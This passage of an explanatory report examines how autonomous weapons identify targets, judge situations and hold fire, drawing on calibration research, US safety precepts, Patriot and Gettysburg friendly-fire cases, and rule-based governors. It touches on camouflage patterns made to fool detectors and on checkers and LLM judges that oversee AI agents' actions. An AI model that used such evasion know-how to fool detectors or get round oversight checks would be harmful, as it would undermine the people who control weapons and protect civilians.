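An enemy also tries to cause errors. Nets and branches hide a vehicle's outline, and designers can now optimise patterns against recognition software. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing with a computer-generated camouflage pattern that significantly reduced the rate at which several detectors found people from drones. Decoys, by contrast, are built to be mistaken for targets. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles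 in Ukraine. A decoy wastes the attacker's munition, but the same weakness puts civilians at risk if an ordinary vehicle shares the features the software relies on.

Equipment changes during a war. Crews in Ukraine have welded metal cages over their tanks to protect them from drones, and some of these tanks now look more like sheds. A network trained on earlier photographs may miss them, and developers can retrain it only once they have enough pictures of the new shape.

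These conditions can affect both error rates at once. If bad weather halved the launcher munition's detection rate and raised its false-alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent, the munition would make 1.9 correct declarations and 10 false ones, and its precision would fall from 49 to 16 per cent.

### Calibration

A score of 0.9 for "launcher" does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent probability that the object is a launcher. Engineers call scores calibrated if about 90 per cent of the objects that score 0.9 are launchers, and likewise for other scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks tended to be overconfident. Rescaling the scores with a single number, fitted on labelled images not used in training, corrected much of the error.

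That correction is reliable only for images like those used to fit it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods and found that good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration as the data became more distorted or unfamiliar.

A change in the mix of vehicles spoils calibration even if each vehicle looks exactly as it did in testing. Suppose engineers calibrate the munition on equal numbers of launchers and trucks, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a launcher. If trucks outnumber launchers by 50 to 1 in the box, the odds become 9 to 50, and the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is only about 15 per cent. The score would have to be about 0.998 for the true probability to reach 90 per cent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix, but the operator may have only a rough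 idea of how much traffic is in the box.

Conformal prediction gives a firmer mathematical guarantee. The software returns a set of possible labels, such as "launcher" alone or "launcher or truck", and the set contains the right label in at least a chosen share of cases, say 95 per cent. The guarantee holds for any network, although an inaccurate one will often return large sets. It requires the new vehicles to be exchangeable with those used for calibration, which roughly means that both groups come from the same mix of vehicles under the same conditions. Enemy crews break this assumption if they add camouflage nets after calibration.

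The guarantee is also an average over all vehicles. Five per cent of 204 vehicles is about ten, and all ten could be trucks to which the software gives the single label "launcher". Calibrating trucks separately solves this, because the guarantee then applies to trucks however many launchers there are. The guarantee still depends on the trucks in the box resembling those in the calibration set, and guaranteeing a very low error rate requires a large number of calibration trucks.

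### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels will label any object, even one its developers never considered. Designers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far the network's internal description of an image is from those of the training images. If the distance is too large, the software reports that it does not recognise the object.

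This check has its own detection and false-alarm rates, and good results on one set of unfamiliar objects may not carry over to another. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar objects reliably in every setting. They also found conditions under which it is possible, but these restrict what the unfamiliar objects may be like, which is hard to guarantee in a war. The check also helps little with the crane truck, which looks familiar because its outline resembles a launcher's.

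Abstention means that the software declines to classify doubtful cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate among the cases it does classify. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence, when the network declined to classify about 40 per cent of the pictures. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's first five guesses, which is far too generous for a weapon. The guarantee also assumes that future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures.

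Under the same assumption, abstention could greatly improve the launcher munition's precision. Suppose it cut the detection rate to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent. The munition would then make 2.8 correct declarations and 0.2 false ones, for a precision of 93 per cent. It would also miss more than one launcher on average. A commander might accept that for a munition that can fly home and be used again, but not for the last defence of an airfield.

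### Why people are harder to identify than equipment

Detecting people is comparatively easy. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, detectors were better at detecting people who filled a large part of the frame than at any other task. But correctly identifying something as a person does not establish whether it is lawful to attack them.

A launcher is military by nature, and its shape is evidence of that, but a person's status can depend on what they are doing. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians lose their protection against attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so someone may be a lawful target while firing a mortar and regain protection after going home for good. According to Sari, the US law of war manual rules out attacking a man merely because he is of military age. Sari also cites Israel's Supreme Court, which required thoroughly verified information about a civilian's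 identity and activity before an attack.

A person's appearance is unreliable evidence of whether they are a lawful target. Members of irregular forces may wear ordinary clothes, farmers may carry rifles, and army medics wear uniforms although the law protects them from attack. Someone digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or repairing a drain, and the two can look identical from a drone for several minutes. An observer might tell them apart by knowing where the person came from, what was in the bag they carried and whether the drain had flooded that week.

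People who label training photographs can identify a launcher by sight, but they often cannot tell whether a person is taking part in hostilities. If they guess, the network learns to reproduce their guesses, and it will get a high score for doing so when tested against the same labels. Face recognition avoids some of this problem by matching a person to a name on a list, but the match does not show what the person is doing now or whether the name belonged on the list.

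## What must the system know about the situation around the target?

Deciding whether a munition should fire at a launcher requires tactical awareness as well as correct identification. Tactical awareness means current knowledge of friendly forces, civilians, orders and the target's condition. Some of those facts lie outside the view of the munition's camera, and others, such as a cancelled order, would not show up in any picture.

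### Perception, comprehension and projection

Researchers who study pilots and control-room staff often use a three-level model of situation awareness that the American engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995. Perception is noticing what is there, such as a vehicle on the road 300 metres from the launcher. Comprehension is working out what that means, here that the vehicle is a bus and so probably carries civilians. Projection is predicting what comes next, here that the bus will reach the launcher in 30 seconds if it keeps moving at 10 metres per second. Each level depends on the one before, so software that mistakes the bus for a troop carrier may predict its arrival to the second and still draw the wrong conclusion.

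How far present systems get depends on the function. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not test results.

| What the system follows | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own position, fuel and weapon | Good, barring jamming and faults | Good, by comparison with set limits | Good |
| An aircraft or missile in flight | Good on radar | Matches speed and flight path to a type, with errors | Good for a ballistic path, poor once a pilot turns |
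| A vehicle on the ground | Fair, worse in bad weather | Matches shape or heat to a type, but rarely establishes who is using it | A few seconds ahead |
| People near the target | Fair in the open, nil indoors | Poor | Poor |
| Orders and friendly positions | Only over a working link | Good for coded messages | Limited |

The weak entries could improve, since large AI models can already describe a scene in words and suggest what the people in it might do next. No public test appears to show how reliably they would do this with images from a small munition's camera on a smoky battlefield.

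### "Adequate mission information"

Rule OSP-1 in the US Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems states that the control entity (the person or software in control) "should have adequate mission information to support safe operations".

Some of the information the guide lists concerns the mission: objectives, the concept of operations, rules of engagement, tactics and procedures, and the data each phase needs. Some concerns the surroundings: available intelligence, weather and other environmental conditions, geographic position, and separation from other systems and users. The rest concerns the system itself: whether it is operating within its defined limits, the status of its weapons and sensors, its remaining life, its general health and any known faults. The guide's examples include loading the right maps and leaving enough time to regain control of a robotic convoy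 after civilians walk into it.

The guide does not specify how much information is adequate. For example, it sets no maximum age for a position report and no minimum distance from friendly troops. It makes sense to leave these limits to each programme, since one set of numbers could hardly suit every unmanned vehicle the guide covers, but two programmes could then comply with OSP-1 while accepting very different risks. The list is also explicitly incomplete, and the entry for detailed considerations is "None". The list omits the target's present condition and mentions civilians only in the convoy example, although "available intelligence" could cover both.

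### Right target, wrong time to fire

Even if the munition has found one of the four launchers in its box and matched it correctly, another munition may already have wrecked that launcher without changing its outline, for example by starting a fire inside the cab. Scorch marks or a missing launch tube might reveal the damage if the camera can resolve them and the developers trained the software on wrecks. Heat is ambiguous, because a burning launcher and one with its engine running are both hot, while a burnt-out launcher cools to the temperature of a parked one. The best evidence is a report of the earlier strike, which the munition can have only if somebody assessed the strike and sent the result over a working link.

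The launcher's crew may be surrendering. If they climb out and walk away with their hands up, the law protects them from attack, although the launcher is still a military objective. A person watching the video could recognise the gesture. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an American Pioneer drone, and the sailors watching its video understood. The munition's camera might capture the same scene, but software trained only to find launchers has no label for surrender, and a munition that homes on radar emissions does not detect people. Developers could add raised hands and white flags to the training data, but enemy crews might then hang white sheets on working launchers to prevent an attack.

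A bus is easier to detect than a surrender, but only if it is in the camera's view. Suppose the munition starts its dive 1,000 metres from the launcher, at 50 metres per second, and its camera covers 100 metres on either side of the launcher. A bus 200 metres down the road, driving toward the launcher at 10 metres per second, is out of view. Ten seconds later the bus is 100 metres from the launcher, but the munition is half as far away as it was, so the camera covers only 50 metres on either side. The bus stays out of view until it reaches the launcher at the moment of impact. A wider lens or a second aircraft would reveal it in time.

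Even when someone has seen civilians, the information may not reach whoever decides to fire. In Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010, analysts watching drone video reported children in a group of vehicles, but the drone's crew did not pass the report on to the ground forces responsible for the decision to strike. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties, according to CNA.

Sensors cannot detect a ceasefire, because a launcher looks the same before and after it takes effect. The system has to receive a message. A munition with two hours of fuel and no communications link will keep searching under orders that are no longer valid. If commanders know in advance when a ceasefire starts, they can set the munition's authority to attack to expire before then. To guard against an unexpected ceasefire, they can only keep each authorisation short. If an authorisation lasts 15 minutes, the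 munition cannot act on it more than 15 minutes after the ceasefire begins.

### A patrol reported ten minutes ago

The remaining danger is to the attacker's own troops. A patrol walking at 1.5 metres per second can be 900 metres from the position it reported ten minutes ago. If the warhead is dangerous out to 100 metres, the munition must avoid the area within 1 kilometre of that position, which is about 3 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, the radius is 2.8 kilometres and the area is about 25 square kilometres, a quarter of the munition's box.

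For a speed *v*, an age *t* and a danger distance *d*, the radius to avoid is

r = vt + d

This also gives a limit on the report's age. To keep the radius to 500 metres, the report must be less than 267 seconds old, or about four and a half minutes. That limit holds only if the patrol moves no faster than assumed. If the patrol might have climbed into a truck that does 10 metres per second, the limit drops to 40 seconds.

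Limiting the age of reports on friendly positions does not help if a report is false or omits a patrol. On 23 March 2003, American A-10 pilots supporting Marines in Nasiriyah, Iraq, heard over the radio that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge, although a company of Marines had already crossed it. The aircraft attacked at least eight times, and CNA attributes the deaths of at least ten Marines to American fire.

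Five days later, near Basra, two A-10 pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were the panels that coalition vehicles carried to identify themselves. Their controller replied that the convoy was well clear of friendly forces. The pilots decided that the objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. The false report was worse than no report because it led the pilots to dismiss correct evidence.

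### The Tornado, March 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Unlike in the launcher cases, the batteries misidentified their targets, but outside information could have corrected the errors.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. As the jet began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The classification rules used flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friend-or-foe (IFF) reply. The rules were very broad because the Army had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.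 The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF did not reply to the battery. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode successfully before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered anyone during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. An unencrypted mode, which all coalition aircraft used, might have given the battery another way to identify the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The computer had already used the lack of a reply as one criterion for classifying the aircraft as a possible missile, so it was not independent confirmation when the crew saw it too.

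The crew were also isolated. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

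US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. This is compatible with the British board's finding that those rules were among the causes, because a crew can follow the rules exactly and still kill two allied airmen if the rules require too little information.

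### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's account, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile.

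According to CNA, an E-3 early-warning aircraft was already tracking the jet and reporting it as friendly on the network. The Patriot system was also tracking the jet, as an unknown, but did not match its track with the E-3's. It then calculated that the supposed missile would land inside the area it was defending. In Endsley's terms, the error was in comprehension, and the projection based on it made the threat look more urgent.

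According to the Post, Central Command said that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who led a later review of Patriot operations, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and fired as soon as a launcher was available. CNA also describes an automatic launch a few seconds after an order to change mode, which makes Hawley's account more plausible. If it is right, the officer did not know the status of his own weapons, a basic item on the OSP-1 list.

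The Central Command summary did not explain the false track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. He also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, but Central Command announced that no discipline was warranted.

### What the Patriot investigations found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was also better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

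The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements in total, two of them against allied aircraft. That is roughly one wrong engagement for every 20,000 friendly flights, which would be an excellent result in a test, but 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were against allies. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

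Other explanations involve earlier causes. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let officers' skills in following other air traffic deteriorate. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops their software. Both fit the British findings on training and classification rules.

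The Defense Science Board recommended better IFF, better information sharing, more operator control and safe return corridors for aircraft. A corridor works even when a transponder fails, but an enemy who discovers the route can use it too.

### The cruiser Gettysburg and Kuwait

Many of the same problems recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. This time people decided to fire, because they mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile while it was approaching its carrier to land. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the ship fired at a second F/A-18 within about a minute, and the crew targeted a third but did not fire.

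Several sources of information had failed at once. According to TWZ's account of the Navy's investigation, Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. To let a helicopter land, the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. Some crew members either did not hear or ignored calls to cease fire.

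The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the whole carrier group, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They still held him responsible because the decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also faulted sailors up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, staying silent about concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025).

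The unknown IFF fault is the detail most relevant to autonomous weapons. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy when the ship's own IFF equipment works, and no evidence at all when it is faulty. A system with no record of the fault will treat a missing reply the same way in both cases. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

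The loss of three American F-15Es to Kuwaiti forces in March 2026 is harder to learn from. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats it as a warning about automation. A later report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three aircraft weakens that interpretation.

### Can anyone write the list in advance?

An engineer might try to make "adequate" precise by listing facts and giving each an age limit. For the launcher munition, the list might require a position less than four minutes old for every friendly unit within 5 kilometres, a clear view of the 200 metres around the target from the last five seconds, an authorisation from the last 15 minutes, and sensors that have passed a self-test. Software could make the munition hold fire if any item were missing or out of date.

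Engineers can test such a list, commanders can see what they are accepting, and a computer will not skip an item out of fear or haste. Many failures in the cases above were omissions that a list can catch, such as unloaded codes, a missing link to headquarters and an IFF fault that nobody had passed on. But a list can also stop a system from firing when it should. A Patriot battery that had to hold fire whenever it lacked a full link to headquarters would have spared the Tornado, and it might also have let a ballistic missile through.

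The opposing view is that no list can anticipate everything that ought to stop an attack. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and would leave those situations to people if they have the time and expertise. The Uruzgan strike best supports this view. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles, because women in Afghanistan often dress that way. Nobody had given the pilots a rule about colours. They realised from what they knew of the country that these were probably women, although too late for many of the victims.

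CNA also argues that following rules is necessary but not sufficient. It cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones, though they were never at fault, because they could not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. The study covered early prototypes, so it is poor evidence about today's cars, but a system can follow all its rules and still cause an accident.

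Human judgment did not save the aircraft in Iraq or over the Red Sea, though. The Gettysburg's captain and the pilots near Basra were free to use their judgment, but their information was wrong or incomplete. So judgment does not remove the need for the items on the list. It is most useful when it gives people an extra reason to stop, as in Uruzgan, and most dangerous when they use it to explain away a missing item. After launch, no one can exercise judgment over a munition without a link, so its safety depends on how often something important happens that the list leaves out.

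Short missions reduce that risk. Suppose such an event occurs at random in a given area, once every 100 hours on average. The chance of at least one is about 6 per cent during a six-hour mission and less than 0.1 per cent during a five-minute one.

A suitable place also helps because it limits what can arrive. If radar shows no civilian ship within 3 kilometres of a patch of open sea, a ship moving at 10 metres per second cannot enter the patch in the next five minutes. The operator can therefore establish before launch that no civilian ship will be in the way, so a short list may be adequate. The operator cannot be as sure on land, where someone can walk out of a house that the sensors cannot see into.

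An engagement over open sea can still endanger civilian or friendly aircraft. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 75 kilometres in five minutes, so the same radar picture is a poor guide to who will be overhead by then. CNA recommends trying autonomous weapons first in easier settings such as underwater and air defence, where civilians are rare, but warns that air defence still carries a risk of friendly fire. The cruiser Gettysburg was at sea, protecting a carrier, when it shot down an aircraft returning to that carrier.

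## How can a system be made to hold fire when it does not know enough?

A list of facts to establish before firing protects people only if something stops the weapon when one of those facts is unconfirmed. Designers can place release checks, which are conditions that software or a person tests, between the program that proposes an attack and the circuits that carry it out. But these checks often rely on the same information as the program they are meant to restrain.

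### The American safety precepts

The US Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems, which updated a 2007 edition, contains 36 precepts for programme managers, operators and designers. The precepts are recommendations, and a programme can depart from one if it documents its engineering reasons and gets approval from the official who accepts risk for the programme. The guide does not override Directive 3000.09. It cites the directive's 2012 version, which the 2023 version replaced. One precept, OSP-1, calls for adequate mission information, and four others deal with weapon release.

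Under OSP-8, a weapon should fire only with the consent of a person, or of a control entity applying an operator's criteria, which can include a location, a time or an event. The department prefers human decisions, but in one of its examples the launch itself counts as authorisation to engage. On that basis, an operator who launches the launcher munition with a target profile and a box on the map consents to all its attacks.

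DSP-4 is meant to prevent unintended release. Arming and firing should each require a separate validated message, in the right order, and each message should result from a separate action by the controller, so that a stray signal or a single mistaken keypress cannot fire the weapon. AI functions should not control the arming and firing circuits. The department adds that "both messages should not originate" within the launching platform, which could mean that at least one message must come from outside or that both must. The difference matters for a munition without a radio link. Its operator could send the arming message before launch, but the firing message would have to come from on board, which complies only under the first reading.

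Two messages can also depend on a single judgement. If the same misclassification of the crane truck as a launcher prompts both, they will arrive in the correct order and the munition will hit the truck.

DSP-6 deals with attacks on friendly or unintended targets. The control entity should validate its choice of target and obtain permission from the command authority before firing. Sensor data should carry a time stamp so that software can check their age, and the operator should be able to override the system until it commits to firing. In one of the department's examples, the permission step prevents an attack on friendly forces because the commander recognises them when the controller has not, and refuses the request to fire.

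Under DSP-14, autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance, and approvals should expire after a time that suits the mission. If the system detects a fault in its target classification, it should alert the operator and stop selecting targets. The detailed notes also call for an operator to validate any target the software selects. A strict reading of the notes would rule out the launcher munition, which OSP-8 appears to allow. But both precepts defer to Directive 3000.09, so a munition that had passed the directive's senior review could probably comply with both.

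### Deterministic checkpoints

The department coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where a person or a simple program reviews what complex software plans to do and can block it. The term includes human oversight even though people, unlike deterministic software, do not always respond the same way to the same input.

In the software version, the checkpoint gives the autonomous function a task, such as searching a defined area for launchers. The function returns a plan, which the checkpoint compares with fixed limits on, for example, area and duration. The checkpoint authorises the plan only if it stays within those limits. In a semi-autonomous mode, the checkpoint instead sends the plan and the result of the comparison to the operator, who decides whether to authorise it.

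The department's model is an aviation standard, ASTM F3269-17, in which a thoroughly tested monitor checks a flight program that engineers cannot fully test. If the program exceeds its limits, a simple recovery function takes over. For a munition, recovery might mean climbing away from the target. The department also advises separating safety software from the rest of the system. In its example, a ground vehicle runs its stability checks and its navigation AI on different processors, so that a navigation fault cannot corrupt the checks.

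Simple checks are attractive because engineers can test every combination of their results, whereas they cannot test every image that a camera might record. If six checks can each return "pass", "fail" or "unknown", there are 3⁶, or 729, possible combinations, and only one of them should permit release. A computer can try them all almost instantly.

Even simple rules need careful testing. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes executable rules for Fluffy, an invented agent with a taser. Fluffy must stop if a person is within 100 metres at night, must stay within 200 metres of home, and may use the taser only under certain conditions. In five scenarios, the rules gave the right answers, but the original tests reported failures because they required every rule to return the same conclusion. That mistake was harmless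 because it raised a false alarm, but a badly written test could also pass a faulty rule.

Engineers are now applying similar checks to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling other software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes checkers that test a model's output before it becomes an action and block anything that breaks a rule, such as an action without prior authorisation. The paper also describes "behavioral contracts", which require only that an agent's probability of complying meet a stated minimum. These give a much weaker assurance, because an agent that complies 99.9 per cent of the time will still break the contract, on average, once in every 1,000 decisions.

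A checkpoint cannot correct a false input. If the munition's classifier labels the crane truck "launcher" with a high score, a checkpoint that requires a high score will always pass it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for withholding fire is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students developed at Georgia Tech. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit his group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning by a machine. The design is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within limits. Arkin's version is a separate module between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out.

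The governor receives the proposed action and the perception system's description of the target, with its degree of certainty. It can also use intelligence from the military network. Its rules include prohibitions, which come from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the rules of engagement for the mission. The legal rules stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. The mission rules are easier to replace.

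If the mission authorises lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility, the software applies its tests in this order:

1. It checks whether the certainty of the identification exceeds a threshold set before the mission.
2. It checks every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack this kind of target, and holds fire if there is none.
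4. It searches for a weapon and release position that would destroy the target with the least civilian harm, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great.

The system holds fire by default because the governor allows an attack only if a rule obliges the system to make it and no rule forbids it. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason so that the operator or the planning software can try something else. If the identification is too uncertain, the system could try to improve it, for example by moving to get a better view.

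The prototype used a table with five levels of military necessity to decide how much harm was too much. The table permitted no collateral damage at the lowest level and "high" damage at the highest. The team described these values as hypothetical. In a real weapon, somebody would have to fill in the table before the mission, without knowing which target the weapon would find.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation, with a drone that proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an authorised kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release position that spared both buildings, although the strike might kill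 the people in the taxi.

In both scenarios, the simulated drone had already identified the enemy correctly, so the demonstrations tested how the governor applied its rules to true information. The team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption, but expected technology to make it possible eventually.

After Arkin proposed the work in 2006, the US Army funded it for three years, but Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes a later medical version of the basic design, which monitors interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

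### Encoding the targeting steps

Another design follows the commander's targeting process more closely. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, divide a hypothetical targeting system into a part that learns from data and a part that applies explicit rules. The learned part lists possible attacks, predicts their results and scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm. It learns the scoring from examples that people have rated. The rule-based part then applies five tests:

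- the attack complies with weapons treaties;
- it achieves the commander's goals;
- it minimises civilian harm;
- its civilian harm is proportionate to its military advantage;
- no other target offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

An attack must pass all five, and the system ranks the survivors by military advantage.

This arrangement makes a refusal easier to explain than a single neural network would, because an investigator can see which test failed. It also requires designers to settle questions that the law leaves open. For proportionality, Kwik and colleagues divide expected civilian harm by expected military advantage and reject an attack if the ratio exceeds a threshold. To minimise harm, they select the attack with the lowest ratio. If one attack has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 2 (a ratio of 0.5), and another has a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10 (a ratio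 of 0.4), the system chooses the second. A commander might defend that choice, but the test is meant to minimise harm and here it selects the attack that does four times as much.

Arkin's governor first tests how certain the identification is, but none of the researchers' five explicit tests checks whether the target is a military objective. The learned part, which is harder to inspect, appears to make that judgment. The researchers accept that separating combatants from civilians may still be very difficult, though they expect easier tasks, such as separating military from civilian aircraft, to become feasible soon. They would check the learned part statistically and the rules by formal and legal analysis.

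Their initial paper presented no implementation. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) later reported a formal model and an experimental verification. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) leaves responsibility with commanders, who must know how reliable the device is and how well it would withstand enemy countermeasures before delegating a task to it.

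### Objections to encoded rules

The most damaging objection is that the system must classify a situation before it can apply any rule to it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a robot with a governor classifies people correctly in a war where fighters wear no uniforms. Arkin argues more broadly that such robots might behave more ethically than soldiers, who can become violent under stress. The paper concedes that robots may one day be statistically better soldiers, but they would need good classification as well as good rules.

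More elaborate rules do not remove the problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing the rules of engagement and the commander's intent as executable clauses, which a "legal interlock" would apply before a system acts. The paper presents this as a way to apply the commander's judgment to every engagement at machine speed, but the interlock would apply a judgment that the commander made earlier about a category.

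Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software always follows its specification. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies this approach to a separate module that constrains a robot's behaviour. The approach could give strong evidence that a governor always applies its prohibitions, but it would not show that the perception system had reported every hospital.

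*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) also raises an objection from the theory of computation. It constructs a choice in which one option is morally better, but no program can determine which. The construction relies on the halting problem, the proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. So no machine can always make the right moral choice. This matters less for a munition that holds fire whenever its checks have not finished within two seconds, because it does not need an answer to every question. The objection still applies where holding fire might be the worse choice, as when a missile is approaching a crowded ship.

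*Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, an article from 2011, criticises the comparison with a steam engine because the governor's designer or operator has a conflict of interest that Watt's customers did not. An engine's owner wants the governor to work because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, whereas an army may gain from a weapon that fires more freely. Arkin's requirement that two people approve changes to the legal rules partly addresses this problem, but both people may belong to the same army, and his design lets operators override individual rules by marking them inactive.

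*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticizes the governor as a bottleneck that can suppress attacks but never propose a better target, and that might block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon becomes useless. Arkin's team made it a bottleneck deliberately, to require a second check before the weapon uses lethal force. Delay is probably a minor problem, since a computer can test a few logical rules very quickly. Wrongly blocked attacks are a more serious problem, and even a simple set of checks can produce many of them.

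### Six checks on one launcher

Suppose the launcher munition finds a vehicle 22 minutes after launch. Its designers have put six checks between the search software and the command to dive. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Check | Required for a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Vehicle at least 100 metres inside the box, to allow for position errors | Pass: 1,400 metres inside |
| Time limit | Impact within 60 minutes of launch | Pass: 22 minutes |
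| Identity | "Launcher" score above the threshold, with no known sensor fault | Pass |
| Protected sites | No site on the no-strike list within 300 metres | Pass: nearest is a clinic 900 metres away |
| Friendly positions | No friendly unit could be within 100 metres | Unknown |
| Valid authority | Permission renewed in the last 15 minutes and not withdrawn | Pass: renewed 9 minutes ago |

The friendly-position check returns "unknown" because the nearest patrol last reported 11 minutes ago, when it was 700 metres from the launcher. At walking pace, the patrol could have covered 990 metres since then, so it may be far away or beside the launcher.

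The checkpoint withholds the command to dive. An "unknown" result blocks release just as a "fail" does, but the next step differs. If the clinic had been 50 metres from the launcher, the check would have failed, and the munition would have abandoned this target and resumed its search. Because the result here is "unknown", it circles and requests an updated position for the patrol.

Suppose the answer arrives after 90 seconds and puts the patrol 2 kilometres away. The munition still can't dive, because it passed the other five checks 90 seconds ago and has to run all six again on current data. It should also repeat them during the dive until it can no longer turn away. If the dive takes 20 seconds, the authority check should require permission to remain valid for at least 20 seconds after the dive begins.

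If no answer arrives, the munition reports the vehicle's position where possible and moves on, so the launcher survives. A commander who finds that outcome unacceptable needs a better way to track patrols.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes an experiment with similar rules, in which large language models direct military equipment guarding a checkpoint. The models must identify unknown vehicles or people before escalating, and default to defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. Operators can't override the safety rules. However, another language model judges whether the decisions follow the rules, so enforcement is not deterministic in the Department of Defense's sense.

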